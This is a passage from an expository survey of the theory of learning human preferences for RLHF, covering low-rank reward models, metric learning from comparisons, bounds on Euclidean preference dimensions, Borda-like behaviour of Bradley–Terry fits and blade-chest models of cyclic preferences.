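Jamieson and Nowak tested this version on human judgments of how similar 100 audio signals were. They treated each signal in turn as the ideal point and ranked the others by similarity to it. The procedure used 14.5% of the comparisons and put 31% of pairs in the wrong order in two dimensions, and used 18.5% and put 29% in the wrong order in three. Most of these errors came from the map, which was inconsistent with 23% of the judgments in two dimensions and 21% in three even when it used all the data. The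 test also understates how much data is needed when no map exists yet, because the researchers built theirs from the full set of similarity judgments.

### Pooling people with a low-rank table

A low-rank model can share the work of finding the relevant features among many people. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, propose a method of this kind, LoCo-RLHF, for cases where the developer knows something about each annotator, such as age or education. It computes a response's score for a person as

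r = Σ x(a)·Θ(a, b)·φ(b)

where the sum runs over all pairs of a person feature a and a response feature b. The numbers x(a) describe the person, and the numbers φ(b) describe the prompt and response. The table Θ records how much each person feature changes the value of each response feature. For example, one entry could represent how much more young children value simple wording.

This table can be very large. The reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, had 4,096 numbers in its last layer. Combining them with 50 person features would give Θ 204,800 entries. LoCo-RLHF assumes that Θ has a low rank r, which means it is the product of a 50 × r table and an r × 4,096 table. With r = 5, the two tables together have 5 × (50 + 4,096) = 20,730 entries, about a tenth as many.

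The method estimates Θ in two stages, using separate parts of the data.

1. It fits the two thin tables to the recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry model, adjusting each table in turn. This identifies the r combinations of person features and the r combinations of response features that appear to matter.
2. It rewrites Θ in terms of these combinations and drops the entries that involve neither a relevant combination of person features nor a relevant combination of response features. If the first stage was nearly right, each dropped entry is the product of two small errors and is therefore very small. The method then estimates the remaining entries again.

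The second stage also gives a range of plausible values for Θ. LoCo-RLHF chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values in this range, which makes it less likely to rely on responses that the data provide little information about.

Lee and colleagues prove that, with N comparisons, the chosen policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows at most in proportion to

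√(((50 + 4,096)·r + log(1/δ)) / N)

for the feature counts above, where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Without the low-rank assumption, the corresponding bound has 50 × 4,096 in place of (50 + 4,096)·r. For r = 5, the low-rank bound is about a third as large if the other factors are equal. Put differently, it reaches the same level with about a tenth of the comparisons. According to Lee and colleagues, most earlier methods for learning from people with different preferences have no theoretical guarantee.

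The guarantee has conditions that could be hard to meet. The first stage must start from an estimate already close to the true Θ. Lee and colleagues suggest getting one by fitting the full table, but this works only with a large sample, which the low-rank assumption was supposed to make unnecessary. The data must also vary in all the features. For instance, if the two responses in a pair never differed in tone, the comparisons could not show who cares about tone.

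In simulations with 20 person features and 29 response features, LoCo-RLHF came closer to the best policy than methods that fitted the full table. It was nearly perfect when the true rank was 1, and its advantage shrank as the rank rose to 5. Lee and colleagues also tested it on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with eight language models' responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. They used scores from ten reward models as the response features, drew the person features at random, constructed a low-rank Θ and simulated the choices. LoCo-RLHF again did best, and its performance stayed stable when they added irrelevant features. These results are good evidence that the method can find a low-rank table when one exists, but they give no evidence that human preferences form one, since no person made any of the choices.

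### When more people do not help

Jamieson and Nowak's procedure requires knowing how far apart the options seem to the people judging them. An embedding gives each option a position, but some of its directions may matter to people much more than others. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, showed how to learn one person's ideal point and the importance of each direction together. Canal and colleagues showed in 2022 that the distance can be learned by combining many people's comparisons, provided that each person makes about d of them, where d is the number of dimensions. In an embedding with 4,096 dimensions, that is still thousands of comparisons per person.

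Adding people generally cannot make up for fewer comparisons per person. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) considers people who share one distance but have their own ideal points. The distance can give each feature its own weight and let features interact. The paper proves that if nobody makes more than d comparisons, where d is the number of features, and the options have no special alignment, then every such distance fits the data perfectly. This holds even with infinitely many people, and even if each person reports exactly how much closer one option is than the other.

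An example with two features shows why. Suppose responses differ in length and formality, and the squared distance between two points is the squared difference in length plus w times the squared difference in formality. A person compares response P, at (0, 0), with Q, at (2, 0), and with R, at (0, 2). Q and R are each closer than P to the person's ideal point, by 2 in squared distance. The table shows three values of w that fit these answers, and what each implies about another response, S, at (0, 4).

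| Weight on formality, w | Person's ideal point | Q closer than P by | R closer than P by | S closer than P by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.5, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| 4 | (1.5, 1.125) | 2 | 2 | −28 |

Any positive weight w fits the comparisons with Q and R if the person's ideal formality is 1 + 1/(2w). Asking a second person the same two questions would not help, because that person's ideal point is also unknown.

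The proof extends this to any number of dimensions, d. Changing the distance changes the predicted answer to each comparison by a known amount. Moving the person's ideal point cancels these changes if the d numbers that determine the new point satisfy one linear equation per comparison. When the options have no special alignment, d or fewer such equations always have a solution. Each extra person adds at most d answers and d new unknowns, so adding people never narrows down the distance.

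The person still makes only two comparisons when P is compared with R and S, but the result is different because these options differ only in formality. All three have the same length, so the person's taste in length cancels out, leaving only the weight on formality and the ideal formality to find. If R is closer than P by 2 and S is further away by 4, the weight must be 1.

Wang and colleagues generalise this to options that lie in clusters, where each cluster varies in only r dimensions. Each person needs only r + 1 comparisons within one cluster. Different people can cover different clusters, and the method combines their comparisons into a single distance. This works even if their ideal points lie outside the clusters.

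The number of clusters needed can still be large. If each cluster is a line, identifying the whole distance takes at least d(d + 1)/2 of them. With length and formality as the two dimensions, that means three lines: one along which only length varies, one along which only formality varies, and one along which both vary. Ten dimensions require 55 lines, and 4,096 require about 8.4 million. Clusters with more dimensions each provide more information about the distance, but they also require more comparisons from each person.

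Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten dimensions and 80 lines. Two yes-or-no comparisons per person were enough for good results, although accuracy fell as the options moved further from the lines. They left tests with real embeddings and human preferences for future work.

### One comparison per person, or two

A developer who wants to serve a population may not need to know what each person prefers, only how preferences are distributed. But that distribution can be impossible to learn from one comparison per person. Suppose half of a population adds 2 to a response's score for each extra unit of length, and the other half subtracts 2. When two responses differ by one unit, 88% of the first half and 12% of the second choose the longer one, so the overall split is 50–50, the same as in a population that does not care about length.

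Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this symmetry to prove that single comparisons cannot identify the distribution of preferences, even with infinitely many people. If half the population has the opposite weights to the other half, every comparison splits evenly, whatever those weights are. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that an even split may also hide answers, such as "no preference", that the forced choice did not allow.

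This matters if the developer cares about more than the average. Halpern and colleagues compare two responses. One is worth 2 to everyone, and the other is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who wants to avoid serving half the population badly would choose the first. To do so, the developer has to know how much people differ.

Asking each person a second question can distinguish a population with opposed tastes from an indifferent one. When tastes are opposed, someone who chooses the longer response once will usually do so again. If each comparison is between responses one unit apart, a person's two answers match 79% of the time in the population with opposed tastes, but only half the time in the indifferent one.

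Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person is enough to find the population's average weights when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Each answer indicates a direction in the space of features that the person prefers. If the developer asks about directions at random, a person's preferred directions are spread evenly around their true weights. The components perpendicular to those weights therefore cancel, and the average points in the direction of the true weights. The population's average weights determine the average utility of every response, which is all the developer needs to maximise total welfare.

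This is consistent with the proof by Gölz and colleagues that any method can lose welfare when each person makes one comparison, because Ge and colleagues give everyone's weights the same overall size. That rules out a minority that cares far more intensely than everyone else.

One comparison per person is still not enough to estimate how far people spread around the average, but Ge and colleagues show that two per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of weights. Single comparisons can be used to estimate features of the distribution that change sign when everyone's preferences reverse, such as the average weight on length. They can't be used to estimate features that stay the same, such as the average squared weight on length, because a squared weight is equally large for someone who loves long answers and someone who hates them just as strongly. But a squared weight is the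 product of two quantities that do change sign, and the average of such products can be estimated from two comparisons by each person. The same method works for every other feature of the distribution, although estimating the finer details accurately may take many more people.

Other kinds of question can replace the second comparison. Ge and colleagues prove that one graded answer per person is enough if people say whether they prefer a response by more than a set threshold, and that almost any threshold works. Chidambaram and colleagues ask each person to choose the best of three responses. In the population with opposed tastes, if the responses have lengths of 0, 1 and 2, people choose the middle one 12% of the time and each of the others 44% of the time. An indifferent population would choose each a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues also mention response times, which can indicate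 how strongly someone prefers an answer.

All of these guarantees depend on shared features. Ge and colleagues assume that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction of the feature space, and Chidambaram and colleagues also need enough variation in the features. Two comparisons help only if the developer knows that the same person made them. Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically omit annotator identifiers, so the developer can't link an annotator's comparisons even if that person judged hundreds of pairs.

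## Theory: rankings that no small space can hold

The savings in the previous section come from spaces with few dimensions, where most rankings are impossible. If people can hold any preferences, some groups will have rankings that no such space can reproduce together. *Euclidean preferences* (Bogomolnaia and Laslier, 2007) shows that fitting every possible set of rankings takes roughly as many dimensions as there are people, or one fewer than the number of options, whichever is smaller.

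### One dimension for each person or option

Two constructions show that this many dimensions are enough. One uses m − 1 dimensions for m options, placing three options at the corners of an equilateral triangle, four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and so on. All the options are equally far from the centre, and each possible ranking can be produced by taking a small step from the centre in the right direction.

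The other construction gives each person their own axis. An option's coordinate on that axis is minus its rank, so the person's favourite is at −1 and their second choice at −2. The person stands far out on the positive side of the axis, where differences along it outweigh differences along all the other axes. For example, two parents who rank four baby names as ABCD and DBAC could stand at (7, 0) and (0, 7).

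| Name | Position | Distance from parent 1 | Distance from parent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −3) | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| B | (−2, −2) | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| C | (−3, −4) | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| D | (−4, −1) | 11.0 | 8.9 |

The distances reproduce both rankings. Two dimensions would be enough for two parents even if they ranked a thousand names, although the parents' points would have to lie further out. As with the earlier map of names, the fit would not help predict how the parents rank new names.

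A profile of n people and m options therefore never needs more dimensions than the smaller of n and m − 1. Bogomolnaia and Laslier also proved that some profiles need at least the smaller of n − 1 and m − 1. With 1,000 people and 100 responses, both limits are 99. Elkind and colleagues write that when the two limits differ, the higher one is correct if people may be indifferent between options. If indifference is not allowed, they write, the exact number is still unknown in some of these cases.

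We know exactly which sizes of profile always fit in the plane. Bulteau and Chen (2022), in *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences*, show that every profile fits if it has at most two people, at most three options, or three people and at most seven options. They proved the last case by computer, finding a placement for each of about 12.7 million profiles.

With eight options, three people can have rankings that do not fit in the plane. Suppose that all three rank option O fifth, and that a different group of them prefers each of the other seven options to O: each person alone, each pair, and all three. The options a person prefers to O must lie inside the circle centered on that person that passes through O, so the seven options must lie in seven different regions, each inside at least one circle. But three circles through a common point divide the plane into at most seven regions, and one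 of these is outside all the circles, which leaves only six.

### The rotating pattern

The lower limit comes from the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which fit in a plane but not on a line. Each ranking moves the first option of the previous one to the end, so with four options the rankings are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. With k people and k options, the pattern fits in k − 1 dimensions but no fewer.

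If four options in a plane are the corners of a rectangle, labelled A, B, C and D in order, no point in the plane can represent a person with the ranking ABCD. From any point, the squared distances to A and C have the same sum as those to B and D. But a person with that ranking would be closer to A than to B, and closer to C than to D, so the sum for A and C would have to be smaller.

Other arrangements obey a similar rule. Any k points in k − 2 dimensions have weights, not all zero, that add up to zero and make the weighted sum of squared distances to the points the same from every position. For the rectangle, the weights are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Elkind and colleagues trace Bogomolnaia and Laslier's proof to this kind of dependence among the options' positions.

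The last step is to arrange the weights in a circle, in the order of the pattern, and add them up one at a time. From some starting option the running total never falls below zero, and from another it never rises above zero. Each of these two options is somebody's favourite. A person whose favourite is the first has the positive weights mostly on nearby options, so their weighted sum is negative. A person whose favourite is the second has a positive sum. But the sum must be the same for everyone, so the pattern cannot fit.

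A single instance of the pattern rules out an exact fit, however many other people and options the profile contains.

### Why almost all random profiles fail

Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, ask how often this happens when every ranking is equally likely. The smallest rotating pattern that does not fit in d dimensions has d + 2 options. For a given set of d + 2 options in a given circular order, each person has a chance of 1 in (d + 2)! of holding any particular one of the required rankings. The pattern is complete when somebody holds each of them. If q is the chance of this, then

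P(the profile does not fit in d dimensions) ≥ 1 − (1 − q)^⌊m/(d + 2)⌋

where the exponent is the number of separate sets of d + 2 options that m options can form, rounded down. In a plane, 100 people give a q of about 94%. With 20 options, there are five separate sets, and the chance of a fit is less than one in a million.

Extra dimensions make the pattern much rarer. The table shows how many people it takes for q to reach 50%.

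| Dimensions | Options in the pattern | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 44 |
| 5 | 7 | about 12,000 |
| 10 | 12 | about 1.4 billion |

These figures greatly understate how often random profiles fail, because rankings can be incompatible in many other ways. A map of 100 people and 100 options in ten dimensions has 2,000 coordinates. Hugh Warren's 1968 theorem on polynomial inequalities implies that such maps can produce at most about 10^7,500 different profiles. There are about 10^15,800 possible profiles of this size, so almost none fit in ten dimensions, even though the rotating pattern with 12 options practically never appears among 100 random rankings.

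### How large the errors are

A map that misrepresents some rankings may still be a good approximation. Thorburn and colleagues therefore take the best possible map of a group's preferences, draw one more ranking at random, and find the closest ranking the map allows. The error is the number of pairs of options that are ordered differently in the two rankings.

Their lower bound on the average error combines two counts. One is the number of rankings that a map can allow. Excluding the rotating pattern leaves at most

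(d + 1)! · (d + 1)^(m − d − 1)

of the m! possible rankings. On a line this equals 2^(m − 1), the number of single-peaked rankings on a fixed axis. The other count is the number of rankings that are close to a given one. Swapping two neighbouring options changes the order of one pair, and at most (m − 1)^k rankings are within k swaps of any ranking. If a map allows few rankings and each of them is close to few others, most random rankings must be far from all of them, even if the allowed rankings are spread out as evenly as possible.

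Thorburn and colleagues find that, in some cases, the average error must be at least 7% of all pairs. For comparison, a random ranking would put half of the pairs in the wrong order.

The true error can be considerably larger. For ten options in a plane, the expression above gives 13,122 rankings, but the exact count from the previous section, Q(10, 2), is only 916 out of 3.6 million possible rankings. Using the exact count, and also counting exactly how many rankings lie within each number of swaps, raises the minimum average error from about 6% to about 12%, or roughly 5 of the 45 pairs.

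Thorburn and colleagues prove their bound only for groups that hold at least as many different rankings as the space allows. In a plane, that means at least 916 rankings for ten options and about 12 million for 100. The condition looks stricter than necessary, since any placement of ten options in a plane allows at most 916 rankings, regardless of the group.

Thorburn and colleagues also could not calculate their bounds when the numbers of people and options both exceed about 1,000. Many AI systems are far larger, such as the recommender systems they mention, which have up to 100,000 dimensions and handle a billion users and 100 billion items. The results could limit systems that rank items by their distance from a user's point, but a recommender mainly uses the top of each ranking, which may be accurate even when the rest is not. A neural network trained together with an embedding might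 also learn the preferences that don't fit the distances.

### Other ways to measure distance

Ordinary distance is one of a family known as p-norms, which measure the distance between points x and y as

(|x₁ − y₁|^p + … + |x_d − y_d|^p)^(1/p)

Ordinary distance has p = 2. With p = 1, the formula adds up the differences on all the axes, which gives the walking distance on a grid of streets. As p grows, the largest difference counts for more, and at p = ∞ only the largest counts. Elkind and colleagues suggest that p = 1 could suit voters who add up their disagreements with a candidate on separate issues, and p = ∞ could suit pessimists who look only at the worst disagreement.

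Zeitlin and Coupette (2025), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, prove that the smaller of n and m − 1 dimensions is enough for every p-norm. For values of p above 1, they again give each person an axis, but people must stand further out as p approaches 1. To guarantee a fit for two parents and four names, the parents must stand more than 6 units out when p = 2, and about 139,000 when p = 1.1. The construction fails when p = 1 because moving people further out does not reduce the effect of differences on the other axes. Earlier researchers had found a different construction for that case.

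These guarantees cover the worst possible profile, so they do not show how many dimensions a particular group needs. A thousand people who judge responses only by length fit on a line, and on a line all p-norms measure the same distance. Zeitlin and Coupette leave open whether another norm would sometimes need fewer dimensions to fit every profile. The argument against the rotating pattern uses a property of squared Euclidean distances, so it does not settle the question for other norms.

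The choice of norm affects which profiles fit. In a plane with p = 1, the option furthest from a person is always the most extreme in one of four diagonal directions, so at most four different options can come last. With ordinary distance, five options at the corners of a regular pentagon can each come last for someone near the centre. Zeitlin and Coupette consider it unclear whether, and when, another norm would make preference models more accurate.

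### Testing whether a profile fits

Fast algorithms can determine whether a profile fits on a line. Peters (2016) proves in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* that the same test is NP-hard for any fixed number of dimensions above one, so no algorithm can be fast on every profile unless P = NP. Even when a fit exists, the number of digits needed to write the coordinates may grow exponentially with the size of the profile.

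The proof arranges the options in pairs. Everyone ranks both options in one pair above both options in the next, and people differ only in the order within each pair. Testing whether such rankings fit in a plane means deciding whether the straight-line boundaries between paired options can divide the plane in a prescribed way. Mathematicians already knew this problem was hard.

Profiles of this kind are also single-peaked, so preferences can be simple enough for majority voting to work well and still require a large space. Suppose eight people all rank A and B above C and D, and C and D above E and F, but each person has a different combination of orders within the three pairs. Their rankings are single-peaked on the axis ECABDF, so majority voting produces no cycles. But these eight people do not fit in a plane, because the three lines that separate the orders within each pair divide it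 into at most seven regions. With ten pairs, the corresponding 1,024 people need at least ten dimensions.

In practice, simple checks usually show whether a profile fits in a plane. In *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences*, Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues (2025) classified 98.7% of the 7,743 profiles in PrefLib, a public library of rankings, in under a second each, often by finding the pattern with three people and eight options. They found that 7,300 of the profiles do not fit exactly, though most of the library consists of sports results and music charts.

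### Random rankings and real ones

The theorems describe which preferences a small space excludes, but they do not show that people hold those preferences. Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge that some rankings are more common than others in practice, and that the effect on their bounds is unclear. Shared structure can rule out the rotating pattern altogether, for example when responses differ only in length and each person prefers those closest to an ideal length. If A, B, C and D run from shortest to longest, nobody would rank them CDAB, because anyone who likes C best has an ideal length closer to B than to A.

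An exact fit is also a very strict test. Suppose 1,000 people rank four responses by length, and four others rank them ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. The 1,004 rankings do not all fit in a plane, even though a single dimension fits more than 99% of them exactly.

Conversely, a perfect fit is weak evidence for a spatial model if the space is large. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings and no special alignment among the responses, a developer could fit any group's rankings of up to 4,097 responses exactly, even if the rankings were drawn at random.

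## Theory: fitting one reward to people who disagree

Ordinary RLHF pools people's comparisons into one score per response, rather than giving each person a position in a spatial model. The highest-scoring response can be one that a majority would vote against, even if everyone judges by the same single feature.

### Average win rates

Suppose responses A, B and C have lengths of 0, 2 and 3. Three people have an ideal length of 0.5 and rank the responses ABC. Two people have an ideal length of 2 and rank them BCA. These rankings are single-peaked, so a majority prefers the median person's favourite, A, to each of the others, in this case by three votes to two.

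To see what a Bradley–Terry fit does with these people, write P(y, z) for the share who prefer response y to response z, and σ for the logistic function. Suppose that each response can have any score r, and that every pair comes up equally often. The fit minimises the sum of −P(y, z)·log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all pairs in both orders. Raising r(y) slightly changes this sum at the rate

Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)]

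where the sum runs over the other responses z. At the minimum the rate is zero for every response, which gives

Σ P(y, z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda score (its average chance of being preferred to another response) times the number of other responses. The right side is the model's prediction of that total. Adding ½ to both sides, to count a tie between y and itself, makes the right side the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the matching condition to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about it in 1929.

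Among the five people, A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2. B therefore comes first, with a fitted score of 0.62 against 0.31 for A and −0.93 for C.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model matches each option's total wins but ranks B above A, although a narrow majority prefers A. This happens because everyone prefers B to C, and those wins outweigh A's small lead over B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes the same pattern with five people choosing a favourite colour.

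The result also depends on how often C appears, even though C is nobody's favourite. If C makes up less than a fifth of the responses the developer samples for comparison, A comes first. Adding paraphrases of C to the pool helps B. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which often produce many slightly different versions of one answer. Their correction gives less weight to responses in crowded regions of the embedding space, but it works only as well as the embedding measures similarity.

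B is a defensible answer because it is on average 0.9 from these people's ideal lengths, compared with 1.1 for A. The Borda rule tends to favour responses that many people find acceptable over responses backed by a narrower majority, and critics say this rewards blandness. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds smaller welfare losses than in the worst cases that Gölz and colleagues constructed. It proves that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the training comparisons come from the same distribution as the model's outputs before RLHF. If the two distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the difference is extreme.

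### Recovering the majority's choice

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many principles of voting theory. They show that it follows majority preferences under certain assumptions. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe the condition as having a single evaluator label each comparison.

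With one label per pair, every recorded preference is unanimous. If the labels contain no cycle, the top response wins all its comparisons, the next loses only to the top one, and so on. The Borda order then agrees with every label.

However, with only one label per pair, the majority on each pair is one person's choice. Suppose a randomly chosen member of the group of five labels each pair. A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the three labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. B comes first more often than A, even though the fit follows the labels whenever they are consistent.

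Collecting several votes on each pair and keeping only the majority's choice does recover A here. Each pair then counts as a complete win or loss, so A has two wins, B one and C none. This is Copeland's rule, and Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems in effect apply it, because their developers treat minority votes as noise.

Developers could also change the loss function. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, replace the logistic loss with functions that flatten out once one response is clearly ahead, so that an overwhelming win counts for little more than a clear one. They designed one version to imitate Copeland's rule and another to imitate the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. For the Copeland version, they prove that the fit finds the right winner for any single pair. This doesn't settle the case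 of three or more responses, where the same scores must fit several pairs at once. Their experiments use synthetic data.

### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

So far each response could have any score. A real reward model computes scores from an embedding, so changing the score of one response changes the scores of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and each person's preferences also follow such a sum. It proves that the fitted reward can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit never does this, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score.

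This example adapts their construction. Responses differ in detail and clarity. Two thirds of people value both equally, and the other third want less detail and do not care about clarity. There are three responses, A, B and C, each with a near copy. Each copy has 0.01 less detail than its original, and the copy of C also has 0.02 more clarity.

| Response | Detail | Clarity | Value to the two thirds | Value to the other third | Fitted reward |
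|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

Everybody prefers the copy of C to C, but the best-fitting weights, about 0.46 for detail and 0.02 for clarity, give the copy a lower reward than C. The comparisons among A, B and C determine these weights almost entirely. The two groups rank A, B and C in opposite orders, and the best compromise spaces their scores evenly. Detail alone produces even spacing, so clarity gets almost no weight. Fitting the one unanimous comparison would require more weight on clarity, which would worsen the fit on a dozen comparisons with much larger differences.

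*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to spending a limited budget. Disagreement keeps the weights from growing, because a large gap between two responses' scores increases the loss when people disagree about which is better. Common comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, then have the most influence on how the weights are divided.

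Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on their parameters. Their counterexamples use more responses as the model becomes more flexible, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule as a solution. It considers only the rankings that some weighted sum of the features can produce, and discards any that contradict a unanimous preference. It then fills each place in turn, choosing from the responses that can still go there the one that wins the most majority contests. The rule returns the majority's ranking whenever that ranking exists and a weighted sum can produce it. But the rule ranks a fixed list of responses, whereas reward training adjusts a model to minimise a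 loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss but consider an ideal dataset, whose comparisons cover every direction of the feature space equally and always involve differences of the same size. By symmetry, how well a set of weights fits one person's choices then depends only on the size of the weights and their angle to that person's own weights. Suppose everyone likes a certain change to a response, but that change lowers the fitted reward. The developer could tilt the fitted weights towards the change without altering their size. This would reduce their angle to every person's weights and improve the fit for everyone, so the original weights could not have been the best.

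Both conditions matter, because unanimity can still fail if differences are larger in some directions than in others, even when the directions are evenly covered. A developer can rescale the differences to the same size before computing the loss, which would give the tiny step from C to its copy as much influence as the step from C to A. Covering all directions evenly is harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving more weight to rare directions or collecting new comparisons, but have not proved how much data this would take.

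Even with the ideal dataset, the fitted reward may not match the majority's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If two groups have different weights, following the majority would mean switching entirely from one group's weights to the other's once the first group's share fell below half. In many applications, a compromise may be preferable.

Large crowds rarely have unanimous preferences, so the result is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response that is better than another by every principle could still receive a lower reward.

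### Information lost and disagreement left over

An embedding with few dimensions may give two different responses the same position, and the reward model must then give them the same score. Dong and colleagues ask how this affects the fit. They compare a reward model's loss with the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve if it knew the true share of people on each side of every comparison. The difference, called the excess loss, splits exactly into two parts:

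excess loss = average of KL(p, p̃) + average of KL(p̃, q)

Here p is the true share of people who prefer one response to the other, q is the share the reward model predicts, and p̃ is the average of p over all pairs that look the same in the embedding. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second probability predicts outcomes that follow the first and is zero when they are equal. The split is exact because q cannot differ between pairs that look the same, so only their average share affects how well q can fit.

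The first part is information that the embedding discards, and the second is disagreement that the embedding preserves but the scores do not fit. In an example from the paper, two thirds of people prefer response 1 to response 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the choice, log(p / (1 − p)), which is log 2 for each pair. These sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But score differences around a loop always sum to zero, so no scores can match all three preferences.

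The paper describes these responses with two yes-or-no features. Together, the features distinguish all three responses, while the first alone distinguishes only response 2 from the others. The table shows the lowest average excess loss for a comparison between two different responses.

| Embedding | Information lost | Disagreement left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
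| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The more detailed embedding shows the cycle, but the total stays the same. In all three cases the best available scores are equal, so the model predicts an even split for every pair.

Dong and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which adding dimensions to the embedding lowers the first part and raises the second, so an intermediate number of dimensions may be best. Their theorems do not establish this, because they prove only that a lower bound on the first part falls and a lower bound on the second rises. The second part need not rise with its lower bound, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of cycles in the embedding may not increase steadily. The best possible total also cannot rise if each larger embedding keeps all the distinctions of the smaller one, because any scores available with the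 smaller embedding are still available with the larger one.

The experiments used Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (human judgments of answers in two-turn conversations). Dong and colleagues embedded the items with two standard text encoders, grouped items that shared an embedding, and fitted one score per group. As they added dimensions, they lost less information but more disagreement remained. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though they claimed this more cautiously for MT-Bench.

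That low point could not have appeared if the groups were nested and the fitting had fully converged, so it probably reflects how the researchers fitted or estimated the scores. In their tests of direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, they kept the model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group. They did not adjust those rewards for each dimension, so the total could rise. Smaller embeddings may still predict better when data are scarce, because a detailed model can fit noise in the sample. The researchers did not test this, since they measured the loss on the full datasets.

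Bradley–Terry scores can fail to fit a group's preferences even when there is no majority cycle. The three people from earlier have ideal lengths of 0.4, 1.8 and 3.6. If responses A, B and C have lengths 0, 1 and 3, two thirds of the group prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Bradley–Terry scores that fit both shares would imply that 80% prefer B to A, but only two thirds do, so no set of scores fits all three shares. Length still explains every choice, and majority voting gives the consistent ranking B, C, A. Liu and colleagues treat preferences like these, which have a consistent majority ranking but no exact Bradley–Terry fit, as a separate case from cycles.

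### Low-rank models without a single score

A model can represent cycles if it scores pairs of responses. Let s(i, j) be the log-odds that people prefer response i to response j. Swapping the responses must reverse the sign, so the table of these values is skew-symmetric, meaning that s(j, i) = −s(i, j). A low-rank version gives each response two short lists of numbers, a and b, and computes

s(i, j) = a(i)·b(j) − b(i)·a(j)

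where the dots stand for inner products. Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced a model of this kind in 2016 and called it blade-chest. A player's "blade" describes how that player attacks and the "chest" describes where the player is vulnerable, so a player does well when their blade suits the opponent's chest.

With one number in each list, every response is a point in a plane. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a(i) − a(j), which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If the points surround the origin, the model can produce a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The following positions reproduce the cycle from Dong and colleagues' example.

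| Response | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.895 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.447 | 0.775 |
| 3 | −0.447 | −0.775 |

For responses 1 and 2, the formula gives 0.895 × 0.775 − 0 × (−0.447) = 0.69, which is log 2, so two thirds of people prefer response 1 to response 2. For responses 2 and 3, it gives (−0.447) × (−0.775) − 0.775 × (−0.447) = 0.69, and the result is the same for responses 3 and 1. The excess loss falls from 0.057 to zero.

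This perfect fit is weak evidence for the model, because two numbers per response can fit any log-odds among three responses. Two numbers are usually too few for four responses, and a larger set may need as many numbers per response as it has responses.

Chen and Joachims tested their model on sports, online video games, peer grading and elections. They found substantial cyclic structure in several of these, especially the video games, where matches depend on how one player's strategy works against another's. A reader comparing two essays, by contrast, may simply consider one better.

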